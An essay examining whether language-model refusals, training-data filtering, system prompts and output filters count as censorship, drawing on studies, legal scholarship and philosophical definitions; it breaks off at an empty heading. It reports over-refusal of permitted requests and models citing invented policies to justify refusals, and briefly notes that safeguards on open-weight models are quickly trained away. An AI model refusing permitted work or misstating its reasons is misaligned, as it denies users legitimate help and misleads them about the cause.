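# Whether refusals and output filters in language models are censorship

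## How models are made to refuse, filter and abstain

A large language model is a computer program that learns from a very large body of text to predict the next word, and uses this ability to write. Its developer, the company that trains it and sets the rules for its answers, usually trains it to decline some requests and state fewer falsehoods, and filters what it writes. Critics call this censorship. Wang and Göksel, in *AI Alignment Is Censorship*, apply the word to every technique for aligning a model with its developer's values, because the techniques stay largely the same whatever they are called. Developers call the same work product design or harm prevention. OpenAI writes in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that it imposes rules that could limit intellectual freedom only where it believes they are necessary for the people who use its models.

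The Oversight Board, the independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, tested ten commercial models for its study *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026). Researchers told each model that a protest was taking place in some country and asked for a flyer critiquing that country's ruler or government. According to AP's *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* (2026), Anthropic's Claude would write such material against Donald Trump or King Charles III but declined to write it against Thailand's king, Saudi Arabia's crown prince or China's leader.

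The Board could not determine why, but it listed possible sources of the cause: the training data, the later training that shapes behaviour, the instructions placed before the user's request, and automatic filters. Any of these can prevent a model from producing the flyer against Thailand's king.

### The text a model learns from

Every assistant begins as a base model, which is trained only to continue text. Its information about the Thai monarchy, for example, comes from documents that the developer collected and kept.

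*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes filtering hundreds of millions of documents to train models that knew little of the biology relevant to weapons. The researchers first checked each document against a list of keywords and kept about 92 percent without further review. The rest could go to a classifier, a small program that estimated from a document's meaning how likely it was to contain the unwanted material. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every document that the keyword check had flagged. Filtering took less than 1 percent as much computing as training.

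With different keywords, the same procedure would remove reporting on the Thai royal family. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (Ball and Hackemann, 2026) cites *Financial Times* reporting that Chinese AI companies already filter politically "problematic" information out of their training data. A model trained on the remaining data would have no particular reason to refuse to write the flyer. It might write one with a slogan and a call to assemble but no grievance, and the user would probably attribute the omission to the model's limited ability.

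People outside the company can also change this layer if they control enough of the public text that developers collect. Fortune (2026) reports that a peer-reviewed study in *Nature* found that Chinese state-controlled media enters training data and can influence how models answer questions about China. A developer may pass on this influence without knowing it.

Restoring what filtering removed means training the model again, either from scratch or on the missing material. How much extra training that takes depends on the test. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models with 6.9 billion weights (the numbers adjusted during training) still resisted relearning the filtered subject after further training on 300 million tokens, or word fragments, of text about it. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered out medical documents and used models with up to about a billion weights. After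 training on about 100,000 tokens of medical papers, their largest model predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model did. They raised that figure about twentyfold by also training the model, at intervals, to predict some of the removed text badly. Predicting the next word of a medical paper is a different test from answering expert questions on biology, so the two results are compatible, but they are a reason not to call filtered knowledge simply gone. O'Brien and colleagues also found that a filtered model could still use the missing information when the request supplied it.

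### Training after the base model

A base model asked for a protest flyer may instead write a news story about the protest, because that is also a plausible continuation of the request. Post-training, meaning all the later training that shapes how a model answers, turns the base model into an assistant.

*Silenced by Design* (El Touny, 2026) describes the usual order of post-training. The developer first trains the model on example requests paired with ideal answers. Human reviewers or other models then rank two answers to the same request. A second program, the reward model, learns to predict those rankings, and the developer adjusts the language model until its answers score well. If the examples and rankings favour declining a certain kind of request, the model learns to decline it. This part of post-training is called refusal tuning.

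Written rules can replace many human judgments. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, a model uses a set of principles to criticize and revise draft answers, and the resulting preferences are used in the next round of training. OpenAI's deliberative alignment teaches a model to reason over written policies before it answers. Neither users nor businesses that build on OpenAI's models can override its hard rules, which mostly concern catastrophic risks, direct physical harm and breaking the law. Its other rules are defaults that a user or business may change. When instructions conflict, OpenAI's take priority, followed by the business's and then the user's.

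These refusals could occur even if no one wrote a rule about Thailand's king. OpenAI concedes that training can inadvertently teach behaviour that its rules do not call for, and that a model may apply what it learned to new situations in ways the company did not intend. A model that has learned to avoid helping people break the law might also refuse requests that involve lèse-majesté, the crime of insulting a monarch, even when Thai law does not bind the user. Google's Gemini 3 Pro did mention lèse-majesté laws when it declined the flyer request, but this is weak evidence because, as the Oversight Board warns, a model's explanation of its own refusal does not reliably show the cause.

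The user sees a refusal as text generated by the model. Because generation is partly random, the wording varies and sometimes so does whether the model refuses, which is why the Board sent every request five times. Reversing refusal tuning requires access to the weights, so only the developer can do it when a model runs solely on the developer's servers. Some developers publish their weights, and anyone with suitable computers can then retrain the model. O'Brien and colleagues report that existing techniques for making safeguards harder to remove from such models fail within several hundred steps of further training.

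### Hidden instructions

Most chat products place a system prompt, a block of text the user does not normally see, before whatever the user types. It specifies what role the model should play and what it should avoid, without changing the model's weights.

Either the developer or a business that builds a product on the model can write these instructions. Anthropic calls such a business an operator. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants Claude to behave, allows an operator to restrict Claude to the operator's core business or loosen some of Claude's defaults within Anthropic's usage policies. A bank's help desk could have Claude refuse requests for the flyer, recipes or homework help. The operator may not direct Claude to work against users' basic interests. By default, Claude should also be willing to tell users what it can't help with, even if it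 can't say why, so that they can look elsewhere.

OpenAI has promised that in its own products, including ChatGPT, it will never use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity. The promise does not cover system prompts that other companies write for the same model.

Whoever controls a model's system prompt can change its answers at once by editing a few lines, and can reverse the change as quickly, without retraining the model. Before the 2024 presidential election, OpenAI added an instruction to ChatGPT's system prompt to refuse general requests about voting procedures in the United States, including registration and mail-in ballots; Wang and Göksel quote the line. Ball and Hackemann describe a shift in the political tone of Grok, the model from Elon Musk's company xAI, after Musk publicly promised to "fix" answers he disliked. The shift apparently came from changes to Grok's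 system prompt.

The Board's researchers used their own system prompt, which told each model to be helpful and follow the user's instructions exactly. An operator's hidden instructions are therefore unlikely to have caused the refusals they recorded.

### Filters on the request and the answer

An output filter is a separate program that checks a model's text and blocks or replaces it. A similar program can check the request before the model starts writing. Some filters match keywords, and others are classifiers like the ones that sort training data. An output filter can keep the user from seeing a usable text, such as a flyer, that the model has already written.

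Occasionally a user can watch this happen. *Financial Times* journalists saw the Chinese model Yi-large produce an answer critical of Xi Jinping and then replace it with a refusal, which Ball and Hackemann say was presumably the work of a filter. More often the user gets an error message or a stock sentence. Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, used such signs to sort refusals in a collection of more than 156,000 model-written descriptions of political figures. They attribute error messages and identical, repeated denials to filters, and individually worded denials to post-training. This is an assumption, and it can be wrong, because a model can also learn a stock sentence in training.

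The developer or the company that hosts the model sets the filters and may let some customers adjust them. When Noels and colleagues ran their tests, programmers with direct access to Gemini could turn off all but one of its safety filters, while people using the Gemini app could not turn off any. The Oversight Board turned off the optional filters in the cloud services it used, so its figures count refusals by the models themselves. Users of an ordinary product might also have output blocked by filters.

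It can be impossible to tell from outside whether a filter blocked a response or the model had learned to decline. El Touny asked Microsoft's Copilot to summarise an article and a report on the use of AI in the war in Gaza, and Copilot declined, citing "blocked content". ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok complied. El Touny reads the refusal as a block that the developer imposed. That may be right, but the phrase alone does not show which mechanism caused the refusal.

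### What each stage demands

Ball and Hackemann compare the stages by what someone would need to misuse them. They group hidden instructions and filters as inference-time control, meaning control while the model is running.

| | Filtering of training data | Post-training | Inference-time control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Pre-training pipeline | Model weights | Access to the running system |
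| Computing needed | Very high | Moderate to high | Negligible to moderate |
| Expertise needed | High | Moderate to high | Low to moderate |
| Ease of modification | Moderate to difficult | Moderate | Easy |
| Depth of modification | Fundamental | Persistent | Superficial |

The ratings are two researchers' judgments, not measurements, though Wang and Göksel also find that controls get cheaper and weaker closer to the user. "Superficial" describes the effect on the model. For a person with one app and no technical training, a filter stops the flyer as completely as a gap in the training data would. The table is more useful as a guide to who could impose a restriction, and how fast. Removing a subject from the training data is a project for a large, well-equipped organisation, whereas adding a line to a system prompt takes an afternoon at most.

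### Four outcomes for the user

Arguments about censorship in language models tend to treat four different outcomes as one. In a refusal, the model declines the task. When output is blocked, a filter withholds the text and shows an error or a stock message instead. In an abstention, the model responds with "I don't know" instead of an answer that may be wrong. For example, it may reply that it has no figure for how many people marched in Bangkok yesterday. In a steered answer, a user who asks for a political flyer gets a finished one, but training or instructions have led the model to soften the flyer's accusations or leave out the worst of them.

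Users can tell that something has been held back only when the model refuses or its output is blocked. An abstention looks like ordinary ignorance. El Touny reproduces a classification that separates requests a model *should not* fulfil from those it *cannot* fulfil, and that places information missing from the training data under "cannot". This classification fails if the developer removed the information on purpose, because the model then tells the user that it can't discuss a subject when the developer decided that it shouldn't.

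Some refusals are also hard to notice. The Board's reviewers counted satirical poems that did not criticize their target as refusals, because the model had not done what they asked. A user with nothing to compare such a poem with might just think it was weak.

Researchers can't tell from a single answer whether a model was steered, so they compare answers from different models. Noels and colleagues used another model to check each description of a politician against lists of human rights, development goals and international crimes. If enough of the models mentioned the accusations of genocide against Joseph Stalin, for example, the researchers counted a description without them as an omission. This method cannot detect an omission that most models share, and it may penalise a model that merely writes short answers. It also doesn't show intent, which Noels and colleagues say is often impossible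 to assess.

In July 2026, the US Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a proposed policy statement about companies that train models to distort factual answers "surreptitiously" for ideological ends, a premise that Calvert (2026) dismisses as speculative in *Chilling Political Dissent*. Developers reject the practice in writing. OpenAI's principles include not steering users with an agenda. Anthropic allows Claude to withhold its reasons for declining, but wants it to be open that it isn't helping, and treats giving a weaker answer without saying so as a fault.

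### Invention, excess caution and divergence

A bad answer may come from hallucination rather than from any of these controls. A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. For example, some models in the flyer tests declined by citing a general policy against criticising named world leaders, then wrote the flyer against Trump or King Charles without mentioning the policy. As far as the Board could tell, no such policy existed. Noels and colleagues counted hallucinations separately from refusals, reasonably assuming that a developer is unlikely to want its model to make things up.

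Over-refusal is the refusal of a request that the developer's own rules allow. Under OpenAI's rules, the model should help with a business plan for a tobacco company without first demanding an ethical justification, so refusing that request would be over-refusal. Whether refusing the Thai flyer also counts depends on what each developer's rules permit, and the invented policy shows that the models' own accounts of those rules are not reliable evidence.

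Divergent reasoning has two meanings that are easy to confuse. It can mean reasoning that produces several different answers, even if they are all conventional, as when someone asked for a slogan comes up with twenty. It can also mean reasoning that departs from the accepted view, even if it produces only one answer, as when Alfred Wegener argued in 1912, against the opinion of most geologists, that the continents move.

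## What "censorship" means and which meaning the charge needs

Two people can agree on every fact about why a model refused to write the flyer against Thailand's king and still disagree about whether the refusal was censorship, partly because the word has had several meanings. According to The Encyclopedia of Political Thought's *Censorship* (2014), Rome established the office of censor in 443 BCE, and its holders counted the citizens and could demote those they thought morally unworthy. The University of Edinburgh's *The Meaning of Censorship* dates the present sense, official and mainly state control of expression, to the decades around John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). Mill also used the word for the pressure of public opinion. Reserving the word for governments therefore has a long tradition, but applying it to companies is not a new use.

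### From any suppression to the official censor

Wang and Göksel define censorship as "any intentional suppression of certain content" in an information system, whether by a state or a company. The definition applies regardless of whether the content is true, who wrote it or why the company suppressed it. They made it broad so that the level of outside scrutiny wouldn't depend on what a company calls the practice. Some computer scientists use the word just as broadly without meaning it as an accusation. *Fundamental Limitations of LLM Censorship Necessitate New Approaches* (2024) applies it to any method that keeps a model from returning impermissible answers.

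Noels and colleagues start from a similar definition, the deliberate restriction, modification or suppression of a model's outputs, and then drop "deliberate" in a footnote because they usually can't observe intent. That is a sensible way to count refusals, but the counts alone can't support even Wang and Göksel's charge, which requires intent.

Some scholars in the humanities use "censorship" to describe exclusions that no censor imposes. Robert Post's introduction to Getty's essay collection *Censorship and Silencing* traces this approach to Michel Foucault, who held that power operates through everyday practices and not only through the state. On this view, every practice of speaking excludes something because it has rules about what counts as a sensible contribution. A physics journal, for example, would never consider a sonnet, even without a rule against sonnets. The sociologist Pierre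 Bourdieu wrote of this kind of censorship as "constituted by the very structure of the field".

In her essay in the Getty volume, the philosopher Judith Butler argues that some constraints on speech come before any speaker and make speaking possible. She calls this "foreclosure" and distinguishes it from explicit censorship by a state or another sovereign actor, a more careful position than that of people who find censorship everywhere, with whom she is often listed. On her usage, the language habits a base model picks up from its training text would be closer to foreclosure, and a line in a system prompt would be closer to censorship.

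Frederick Schauer, a legal scholar, objects in the same volume that the concept is in trouble if the word covers every process that shapes what people can say, because people still use it for something avoidable and especially bad. He suggests that calling something censorship states a conclusion about "the allocation of content-determining authority". Someone who says that politicians censor art when they attach conditions to public grants means that artists, not politicians, should decide which art gets the money. Someone who calls the Thai refusal censorship would likewise mean that the user, not the developer, should decide what goes on a flyer. *Steering the CensorShip* (2025), a technical paper, makes much the same point. People typically call a restriction censorship when they find it undesirable, so one observer may call it that while another calls it a safety measure.

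Schauer is probably right about how people use the word, but his account is little help as a definition here. Anyone who adopted it would have to settle who ought to control a model's answers before saying whether a refusal was censorship.

Other philosophers have tried to define the act without judging it. In *The Possibility and Defensibility of Nonstate 'Censorship'*, Cohen and Cohen say that one agent censors another by intentionally denying them some liberty to express themselves or communicate. They accept that, on this definition, a parent censors a child by making them be quiet at bedtime, and a journal editor censors an author by rejecting a manuscript without review. An accidental restriction, such as a neighbour's lawnmower drowning out a conversation, doesn't count as censorship.

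Kay Mathiesen's 2008 definition adds the censor's reason. As the University of Derby's *The nature of censorship* quotes it, a censor limits access to an expression that its author has made public, in the belief that "it will be a bad thing if people access the content". In *Private Censorship*, the philosopher J.P. Messina lists more reasons. He defines censorship as "the attempted suppression of expressive content on the grounds that it is dangerous", that it threatens moral, political or religious orthodoxy, or that it would hurt the suppressor's material interests. His examples include the United States jailing Charles Schenck for a pamphlet against the draft in the First World War, and the broadcaster CBS cutting a musical number about Chinese censorship from one of its dramas. Neither definition requires that a government be involved.

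In *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?*, Yadav, Ortu and colleagues (2025) classify language models' refusals by subject. They treat refusals as censorship when they suppress politically sensitive content, often under outside norms or pressure. They recognise that selective framing can also be censorship, but leave it out of their study.

The narrowest meaning is the legal one. A definition in a Dartmouth research guide describes a system of vetting and prohibition under a censor, "an official given a mandate by a government". Its historical core is prior restraint, a ban before publication rather than a punishment afterwards. Hjerrild notes in a dissertation on the subject that Denmark's constitution has explicitly protected against censorship and other preventive measures for 175 years. Fish describes the American version in *The first* as not having to ask the government's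 permission to say something. An output filter resembles prior restraint because it checks a text before anyone can read it. But its operator is usually a company rather than a government, and under the legal meaning that matters more than the timing.

### The human rights test for restrictions

International law has a detailed test for restrictions on speech, which could be mistaken for a definition of censorship. Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (ICCPR), a treaty between states, protects the freedom to "seek, receive and impart information and ideas of all kinds", regardless of frontiers, in the text that the Carter Center reproduces. A state that restricts this freedom must meet four conditions.

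- **Legality.** A law must provide for the restriction.
- **Legitimate aim.** The restriction must serve one of the aims in the treaty. The Abdorrahman Boroumand Center's *International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, Article 19.3* lists them: the rights or reputations of others, national security, public order, and public health or morals.
- **Necessity.** The state must need the restriction to achieve that aim.
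- **Proportionality.** The measure must suit its aim, must be the least intrusive one that would work, and must be in proportion to the interest it protects. Media Defence quotes the UN Human Rights Committee, the treaty's expert body, as holding officials and judges to this standard when they apply the law, as well as the people who draft it.

Suppose a government passed a law requiring developers to block working instructions for bombs. The restriction would be set out in law and serve a recognised aim, public order, and the government could argue that no milder measure would work. If the law made models refuse every question about explosives, including those from mining students, it would probably be disproportionate. Other laws fail more directly. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *Human Rights Committee* reports that the Committee, in General Comment No. 34, its guide to Article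 19, says blasphemy laws and laws that punish opinions about historical facts are incompatible with the treaty.

The test determines whether the state may impose a restriction, but it does not settle whether the restriction is censorship. A wartime ban on printing troop positions might meet all four conditions, yet the officer who removes the positions from a newspaper is still a military censor. A law against all loudspeakers might fail the test because it is too broad, even though it applies regardless of what people say through them.

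The conditions also fit companies poorly, because a developer's content policy is not a law and the first condition can't apply to it as written. The United Nations' General Comment No. 34 does require states to protect people from private acts that would impair free expression, but only to the extent that the treaty's rights can apply between private parties. A developer can still use the remaining conditions to judge its own rules, by asking what harm a refusal prevents and whether a narrower refusal would also prevent it.

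### The charge as an argument

The charge against developers is easier to test when its steps are separate:

1. Tuning a model intentionally suppresses content.
2. The content is somebody's expression, or something that somebody has a right to receive.
3. The suppressor has power over that person.
4. The suppressor acts because of the ideas in the content.

Therefore, tuning a model is censorship.

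Few definitions need all four premises.

| Definition | 1. Intentional suppression | 2. Someone's expression or right | 3. Power | 4. Because of the ideas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Göksel | Needed | Not needed | Only that the suppressor is a state or corporation | Not needed |
| Cohen and Cohen | Needed, and it must succeed | Needed: somebody's liberty to communicate | Enough to succeed | Not needed |
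| Mathiesen | Needed | An expression that its author made public | Not needed | Needed: a belief that access would be bad |
| Messina | Needed, but an attempt is enough | Expressive content, with no right required | Not needed | Needed, unless the motive is material interest |
| Legal meaning | Needed | Needed | Needed: the power of the state | Usually |

The first premise is true of much refusal tuning, because developers write down what they want their models to decline, but it is false of refusals that nobody planned. One example may be a model that learned to avoid helping criminals and now also declines to write about lèse-majesté. Wang and Göksel ask how common "unintended censorship" is, even though their own definition of censorship rules it out.

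They stretch the premise further by claiming that *all* alignment is censorship, on the grounds that alignment techniques make some outputs more probable and others less. A model's probabilities for the next word must add up to one, so any training that makes one continuation more likely makes others less likely. If that counted as suppression, teaching a model to answer French questions in French would censor English. The word "intentional" excludes this case, because the trainer wants French answers and isn't trying to suppress English. It also excludes much of post-training, including the part that teaches a base model to answer questions at all.

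Mathiesen's wording is hard to apply to language models, even setting aside whether anything a model writes is anyone's speech. Her censor limits access to something an author has already made public. A developer who removes newspaper reports on the Thai royal family from the training data to keep readers from their contents comes close to this description. On a strict reading, a model that declines to write a new flyer does not, because the flyer doesn't exist yet. On a more generous reading, refusing to write a kind of text limits access to published texts of that kind.

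Some writers see power, the subject of the third premise, as the whole point of censorship. An essay in Index on Censorship, a magazine that documents the suppression of speech, calls censorship an instrument for gaining or keeping power, whether the holder is a person, an institution or a state. A developer plainly has power over what its model writes, but its power over the user depends on whether the user can go elsewhere. Cohen and Cohen treat censorship as a matter of degree, and measure it by how many people it constrains, how effectively, in how many settings and for how long. On that scale, one refusal by one chatbot is trivial, but the same refusal by every model that people rely on for years would be serious. Wang and Göksel argue that this danger is real because training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, which few companies can afford.

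The fourth premise is the most useful for distinguishing a refused bomb recipe from a refused question about Tiananmen Square, but only if "ideas" means opinions or accounts of events. Messina reads the condition more broadly. He includes news organisations that dropped recipes for homemade soap because their advertisers sold soap, and a recipe is neither an opinion nor an account of events.

A critic who establishes only the first premise has shown that a company deliberately controls what its product writes, which developers already say in their published rules. The word "censorship" gets its accusatory force from cases like Schenck's, in which all four premises hold and a man goes to prison. A critic who proves the charge in Wang and Göksel's sense but expects readers to react as they would to Schenck's case has changed the word's meaning partway through the argument.

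The charge is worth making only if "censorship" has a meaning close to Mathiesen's or Messina's, in which someone deliberately suppresses material because of its content. Premises 2 and 3 then help determine how serious the censorship is and who has grounds to complain. Whether it was justified is a separate question, which the conditions from Article 19 help answer.

### Editors, moderators and corrected errors

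Newspaper editors reject most of what people send them, and hardly anyone calls this censorship. For Messina, the difference lies in the editor's reasons. An editor who rejects an article to make room for a better one is selecting, but an editor who rejects it because it would embarrass the paper's owner is censoring. The same person can do both. Messina cites the historian Robert Darnton, who found that many official censors spent much of their time as something like literary critics, approving good books and sparing the public bad ones.

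Language models have no fixed number of pages to share among their users, so a developer can't cite a shortage of space to justify refusing to write a flyer. Space does matter within a single answer. A two-hundred-word description of Stalin has to leave out almost everything, so an omission may be ordinary selection, though it would be hard to justify leaving out the accusations of genocide because of length. Relevance is another legitimate reason to exclude something. Messina's example is a biology professor who stops a student's speech about the arms industry because the class is about biology. A bank has the same reason for telling its help-desk assistant to decline requests for flyers.

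When social media companies remove or restrict posts, it is usually called moderation. Some moderation is censorship on Messina's definition, such as removing a post because the company judges its message dangerous. The comparison with chatbots is imperfect because moderators act on something another person has written and posted.

People self-censor when they hold back their own words for fear of the consequences. Researchers sometimes say that a model "self-censors", as Ball and Hackemann do when describing Western models that avoid certain topics in Simplified Chinese. Taken literally, this assumes that the model has something to say and a reason to fear saying it. The word is safer when applied to developers. An executive who drops a political subject from a product because a regulator might object is self-censoring in the ordinary sense, except that the resulting restriction falls on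 the product's users.

Error correction is the hardest to separate from censorship, because a developer who trains a model to stop repeating a falsehood has intentionally suppressed content. One test is whether the developer would still suppress the statement if it turned out to be true. If a model gives ten times the correct dose of a drug, the developer removes the number because it is wrong and would restore it if it proved right. A developer who blocks accounts of a massacre to please a government would block them even if they were accurate. The test is only as reliable as the evidence about the developer's motive, and governments that suppress true reports often call them false.

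### Five cases

Five examples show how much the definitions differ. In the first, a user asks for a working bomb recipe and the model declines. In the second, a user asks what happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989 and the model won't discuss it. The third is the false dose, which the developer has trained the model to stop giving. In the fourth, a teacher preparing a history lesson asks for the exact wording of a segregationist's speech, and the model refuses because the speech contains a slur. In the fifth, a user asks for a poem about a death in the family and the model declines because the theme is too dark.

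The entries for Mathiesen use the generous reading of her definition.

| Case | Wang and Göksel | Mathiesen | Messina | Yadav and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bomb recipe | Yes | Yes | Yes, as dangerous | No |
| Tiananmen question | Yes | Yes | Yes, as a threat to orthodoxy | Yes |
| False medical dose | Yes | No, if the model made it up | Unclear | No |
| Slur in a history lesson | Yes | Yes | Probably | Only if politics is the reason |
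| Poem refused as too dark | Only if the developer meant it | Only if the developer meant it | Only if the developer meant it | No |

The legal meaning has no column because every entry would be the same: the refusal is censorship only if a government is responsible for it. Chinese rules make this a realistic possibility for the Tiananmen question.

The false dose is the hardest case. Wang and Göksel's definition counts the correction as censorship, which seems a good reason to think the definition is too broad. Mathiesen's definition doesn't count it, because no author published the number. The model can still tell a user that a quack once recommended the dose, so nobody has lost access to anything that existed before. Messina's definition is harder to apply, because a wrong dose is also dangerous and the developer may well want to correct it for both reasons. Much depends on whether a number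 made up by a program is "expressive content", and he was not writing about such cases.

The developer presumably bans the slur to stop people from using the model to insult others, and blocks the teacher's lesson only as a side effect. Yadav and colleagues note that automated moderation still struggles to distinguish using an offensive term from mentioning it. But a developer who bans the word in every context has deliberately decided that nobody may read it, including the teacher. I would count that as censorship with a poor justification, because a narrower rule would protect people just as well.

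Which definition of censorship the poem refusal meets depends on the developer's intent, though the user sees the same text either way. If the developer's own rules allow sad poems, the refusal is an over-refusal and counts as censorship only in the loosened sense of Noels and colleagues. If the company decided to keep death out of its product because gloom is bad for sales, the refusal meets Messina's definition, which refers to material interests.

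### If censorship is not always wrong

Wang and Göksel concede that "censorship isn't always inherently objectionable". This makes their thesis easier to defend but much less damaging to developers, who can accept that refusing to provide a bomb recipe is censorship in Wang and Göksel's sense and still refuse.

They insist on the word anyway because, they argue, discussions of AI risk mostly concern models or users that become too powerful, and seldom the companies and governments that control the models. "Alignment" sounds like something no reasonable person could oppose, while "censorship" makes people ask who is in charge. The complaint about vocabulary is fair, but their own phrase "content control" would prompt the same question without prejudging any case.

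Wang and Göksel's more substantial claim is that the control of language models will be worse than the control of social media. In the United States, Section 230 makes it difficult to hold platforms liable for what their users post. Developers argue that their models produce content and don't merely host it, so they may lack this protection and have a reason to suppress too much. Wang and Göksel report that ChatGPT refused a lock-picking query of a kind that Instagram would let people post. They also warn that new models learn partly from text that older models wrote, so a gap in one generation can pass to the next. Neither claim depends on whether the practice is called censorship. The argument about liability is plausible, but one lock-picking query is weak evidence for it, and they don't measure whether gaps pass between generations.

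The same goes for their remedies, which include standard transparency reports, appeals against refusals, open training data, and funding for research on measuring and getting around restrictions. An appeals process makes sense only if some refusals are right and others wrong. Wang and Göksel ask where the line for responsible moderation should be, but they don't answer the question.

Joshi (2024), in *The Censor's Burden*, proposes a demanding standard, under which censors must be justified in believing both that a claim is false and that no future evidence could seriously challenge that judgment. Suppressing a false claim about the dose of a drug that doctors have prescribed for decades may come close to meeting this standard, but suppressing a disputed claim about a new epidemic almost certainly won't. The standard applies only when claims are suppressed for being false. A bomb recipe is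 dangerous because it is correct, so certainty about its truth counts in favour of withholding it. To justify refusing to provide one, the developer has to show that the refusal makes an attack less likely.

### The same methods for safety and oppression

Ball and Hackemann take a middle position. They adopt a dictionary definition of censorship, in which "an authority limits the ideas that people are allowed to express", and treat manipulation, such as steering a model to distort facts, as a separate danger. They start from the usual account of alignment as making AI systems behave in line with human intentions and values. The methods don't determine whose intentions these are. A developer can therefore use the same methods to train a model to withhold information about a historical event or instructions for a bomb, and each improvement in the methods can serve both purposes. They compare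 this with nuclear physics, which led to both power stations and weapons.

The reasoning holds for refusal tuning and filters, and the Chinese chatbots that decline to discuss Tiananmen are evidence that the second use already exists. Ball and Hackemann are describing a risk; they don't claim that this makes any particular refusal censorship, and it doesn't. An improved classifier that reliably distinguishes a bomb recipe from chemistry homework would spare students many pointless refusals, but the same precision would let a government remove mentions of one massacre from a model's answers and leave the rest of the country's history intact, which users would find harder to notice than a clumsy ban.

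Since every form of alignment suppresses or alters some output, they need a way to identify misuse. They count a use as misuse if it violates internationally recognised human rights, including freedom of expression and access to information, or if it serves the private interests of a few powerful actors at the expense of billions of users who can neither see the decision nor do anything about it. They admit that judgments about other cases, such as the boundary between free speech and hate speech, will always depend partly on the judge's own culture.

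The first criterion gives sensible results in those of the five cases that involve a government. Under it, a state order to block questions about Tiananmen is misuse, but a carefully drawn order to block bomb recipes is not. This distinction depends on the conditions for permissible restrictions, because the right to receive information would by itself count against both orders. The criterion is less certain when a company acts on its own initiative because, according to General Comment No. 34, human rights apply between private parties only to some extent.

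The second criterion fills part of this gap but has its own problems. Every commercial product serves its company's interests, so the criterion depends mostly on what "at the expense of" means. A company that bans sad poems to protect its brand serves a private interest, and users have no say in it, yet it would be strange to class this with political repression. The criterion can also miss serious cases. A developer might sincerely believe that a religion is harmful and train a model never to describe it favourably. He gains nothing by it and thinks he is doing the public a service. Ball and Hackemann clearly want to include owners who impose their ideology, since they discuss Elon Musk's changes to Grok at length. The criterion would therefore be better if it said that "private interests" include convictions as well as profit.

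Ball and Hackemann also consider the view that alignment research should stop. The argument is that people can write a radical pamphlet in Microsoft Word, and nobody expects Microsoft to check every document for harmful content. On this view, even jailbreaks, prompts that get round a model's safeguards, help protect freedom, much as private networks help people evade internet censorship. They reject a halt because models without safeguards can help criminals and harm vulnerable users. The comparison with Word is weak for the bomb recipe, since Word does not supply the instructions. It is much stronger for someone who already knows what she wants to say about Thailand's king and only needs help putting it on a flyer.

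One opposing argument is that they exaggerate the danger, because democracies have courts and constitutions to prevent abuse. They reply that this protection depends on states that are willing and able to enforce it, and that in the United States the First Amendment may even protect a private company that manipulates its model's answers. A practice could then be misuse by their second criterion and still be legal. This is partly why they favour independent audits and a variety of competing models over relying on the law alone, though variety helps the user with the flyer only if at least one of the other models will write it.

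## Whose expression a refusal restricts

The charge of censorship holds only if the developer has power over someone whose expression it suppressed or who had a right to receive what the model withheld. When a model declines to write the flyer against Thailand's king, that person could be the model, the developer, the user who wants the flyer, a reader who wants to know what the king has done, or an author whose writing about him was in the training data.

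Most of the work on this question comes from American lawyers, who want to know whether the First Amendment covers what a model writes. The amendment restrains only the government, so it can't make a company's refusal unlawful. The legal arguments are still useful here because many of them depend on whose speech a model's output is.

### The model and the developer

Of those whose expression a refusal might restrict, the model is the easiest to rule out. Volokh, Lemley and Henderson (2023), in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output*, argue that the First Amendment should protect AI output, but not for the model's sake, because as far as they can tell current programs have no self to express. *The Listener's First Amendment* recalls a case in which a federal appeals court refused to hear a free-speech claim on behalf of Blackie the Talking Cat because a cat is not a person. By contrast, a 2017 article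 by Massaro, Norton and Kaminski, cited in Bassini's *Speech without a Speaker* (2025), found that speech rights for advanced AI would fit the usual reasons for protecting speech. But nobody has shown that a refusal stops a present-day model from saying something it wants to say.

The developer has a better claim to be the speaker, but if it is, the charge of censorship fails, because a company that keeps quiet has not silenced anyone else. Volokh and colleagues compare the developer, which selects training data and rewards some answers over others, with a newspaper publisher who hires reporters and establishes procedures to produce reliable reporting. But they also raise doubts about this comparison, because hiring and firing affect what a company says too, and the First Amendment presumably doesn't protect every such decision. The developer's employees have also usually not written, or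 even seen, the model's output. The legal scholar Dan Burk compares AI output to patterns in clouds, in which people find a meaning that nobody put there.

Unlike clouds, language models have developers, who design them to write things that people understand and train them to write some kinds of text and not others. Volokh and colleagues conclude that whether developers can claim the output as their own expression is a hard question, and that courts may never need to answer it. Bassini is more sceptical and thinks it would be practically impossible to identify a definite speaker, because a model can depart from what its programmers put into it.

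Planned refusals are easier to attribute to the company than most of a model's output, because employees discussed, drafted and approved the rule that the model must decline a certain kind of request. No employee foresaw what the model would write about, for example, traffic in Bangkok. If anything a model produces is the company's own expression, a planned refusal probably is. But no employee decided on an accidental refusal, such as one that a model generalised from its training on lawbreaking.

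Developers can also appeal to *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 US Supreme Court decision about social media. The Court found that platforms make expressive choices, protected by the First Amendment, when they decide which users' posts to display and in what order. A developer's position is better in one respect, because a platform removes something another person wrote, while a developer only declines to produce something new. But Justice Barrett, in a separate opinion, questioned whether the choices of algorithms that rely on language models reflect the editorial judgment that the amendment protects. *The Disintegration of Free Speech* (2026) cites an article by Amanda Peters, who argues that an AI may look like an editor without serving the values behind the First Amendment.

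If developers clearly won on this point, the government couldn't easily force a company to produce the flyer, but the company's refusal could still be censorship in the broader senses of the word. CBS didn't need the government's permission to cut its musical number about Chinese censorship, but Messina still counts the cut as censorship.

### The ruling in Garcia

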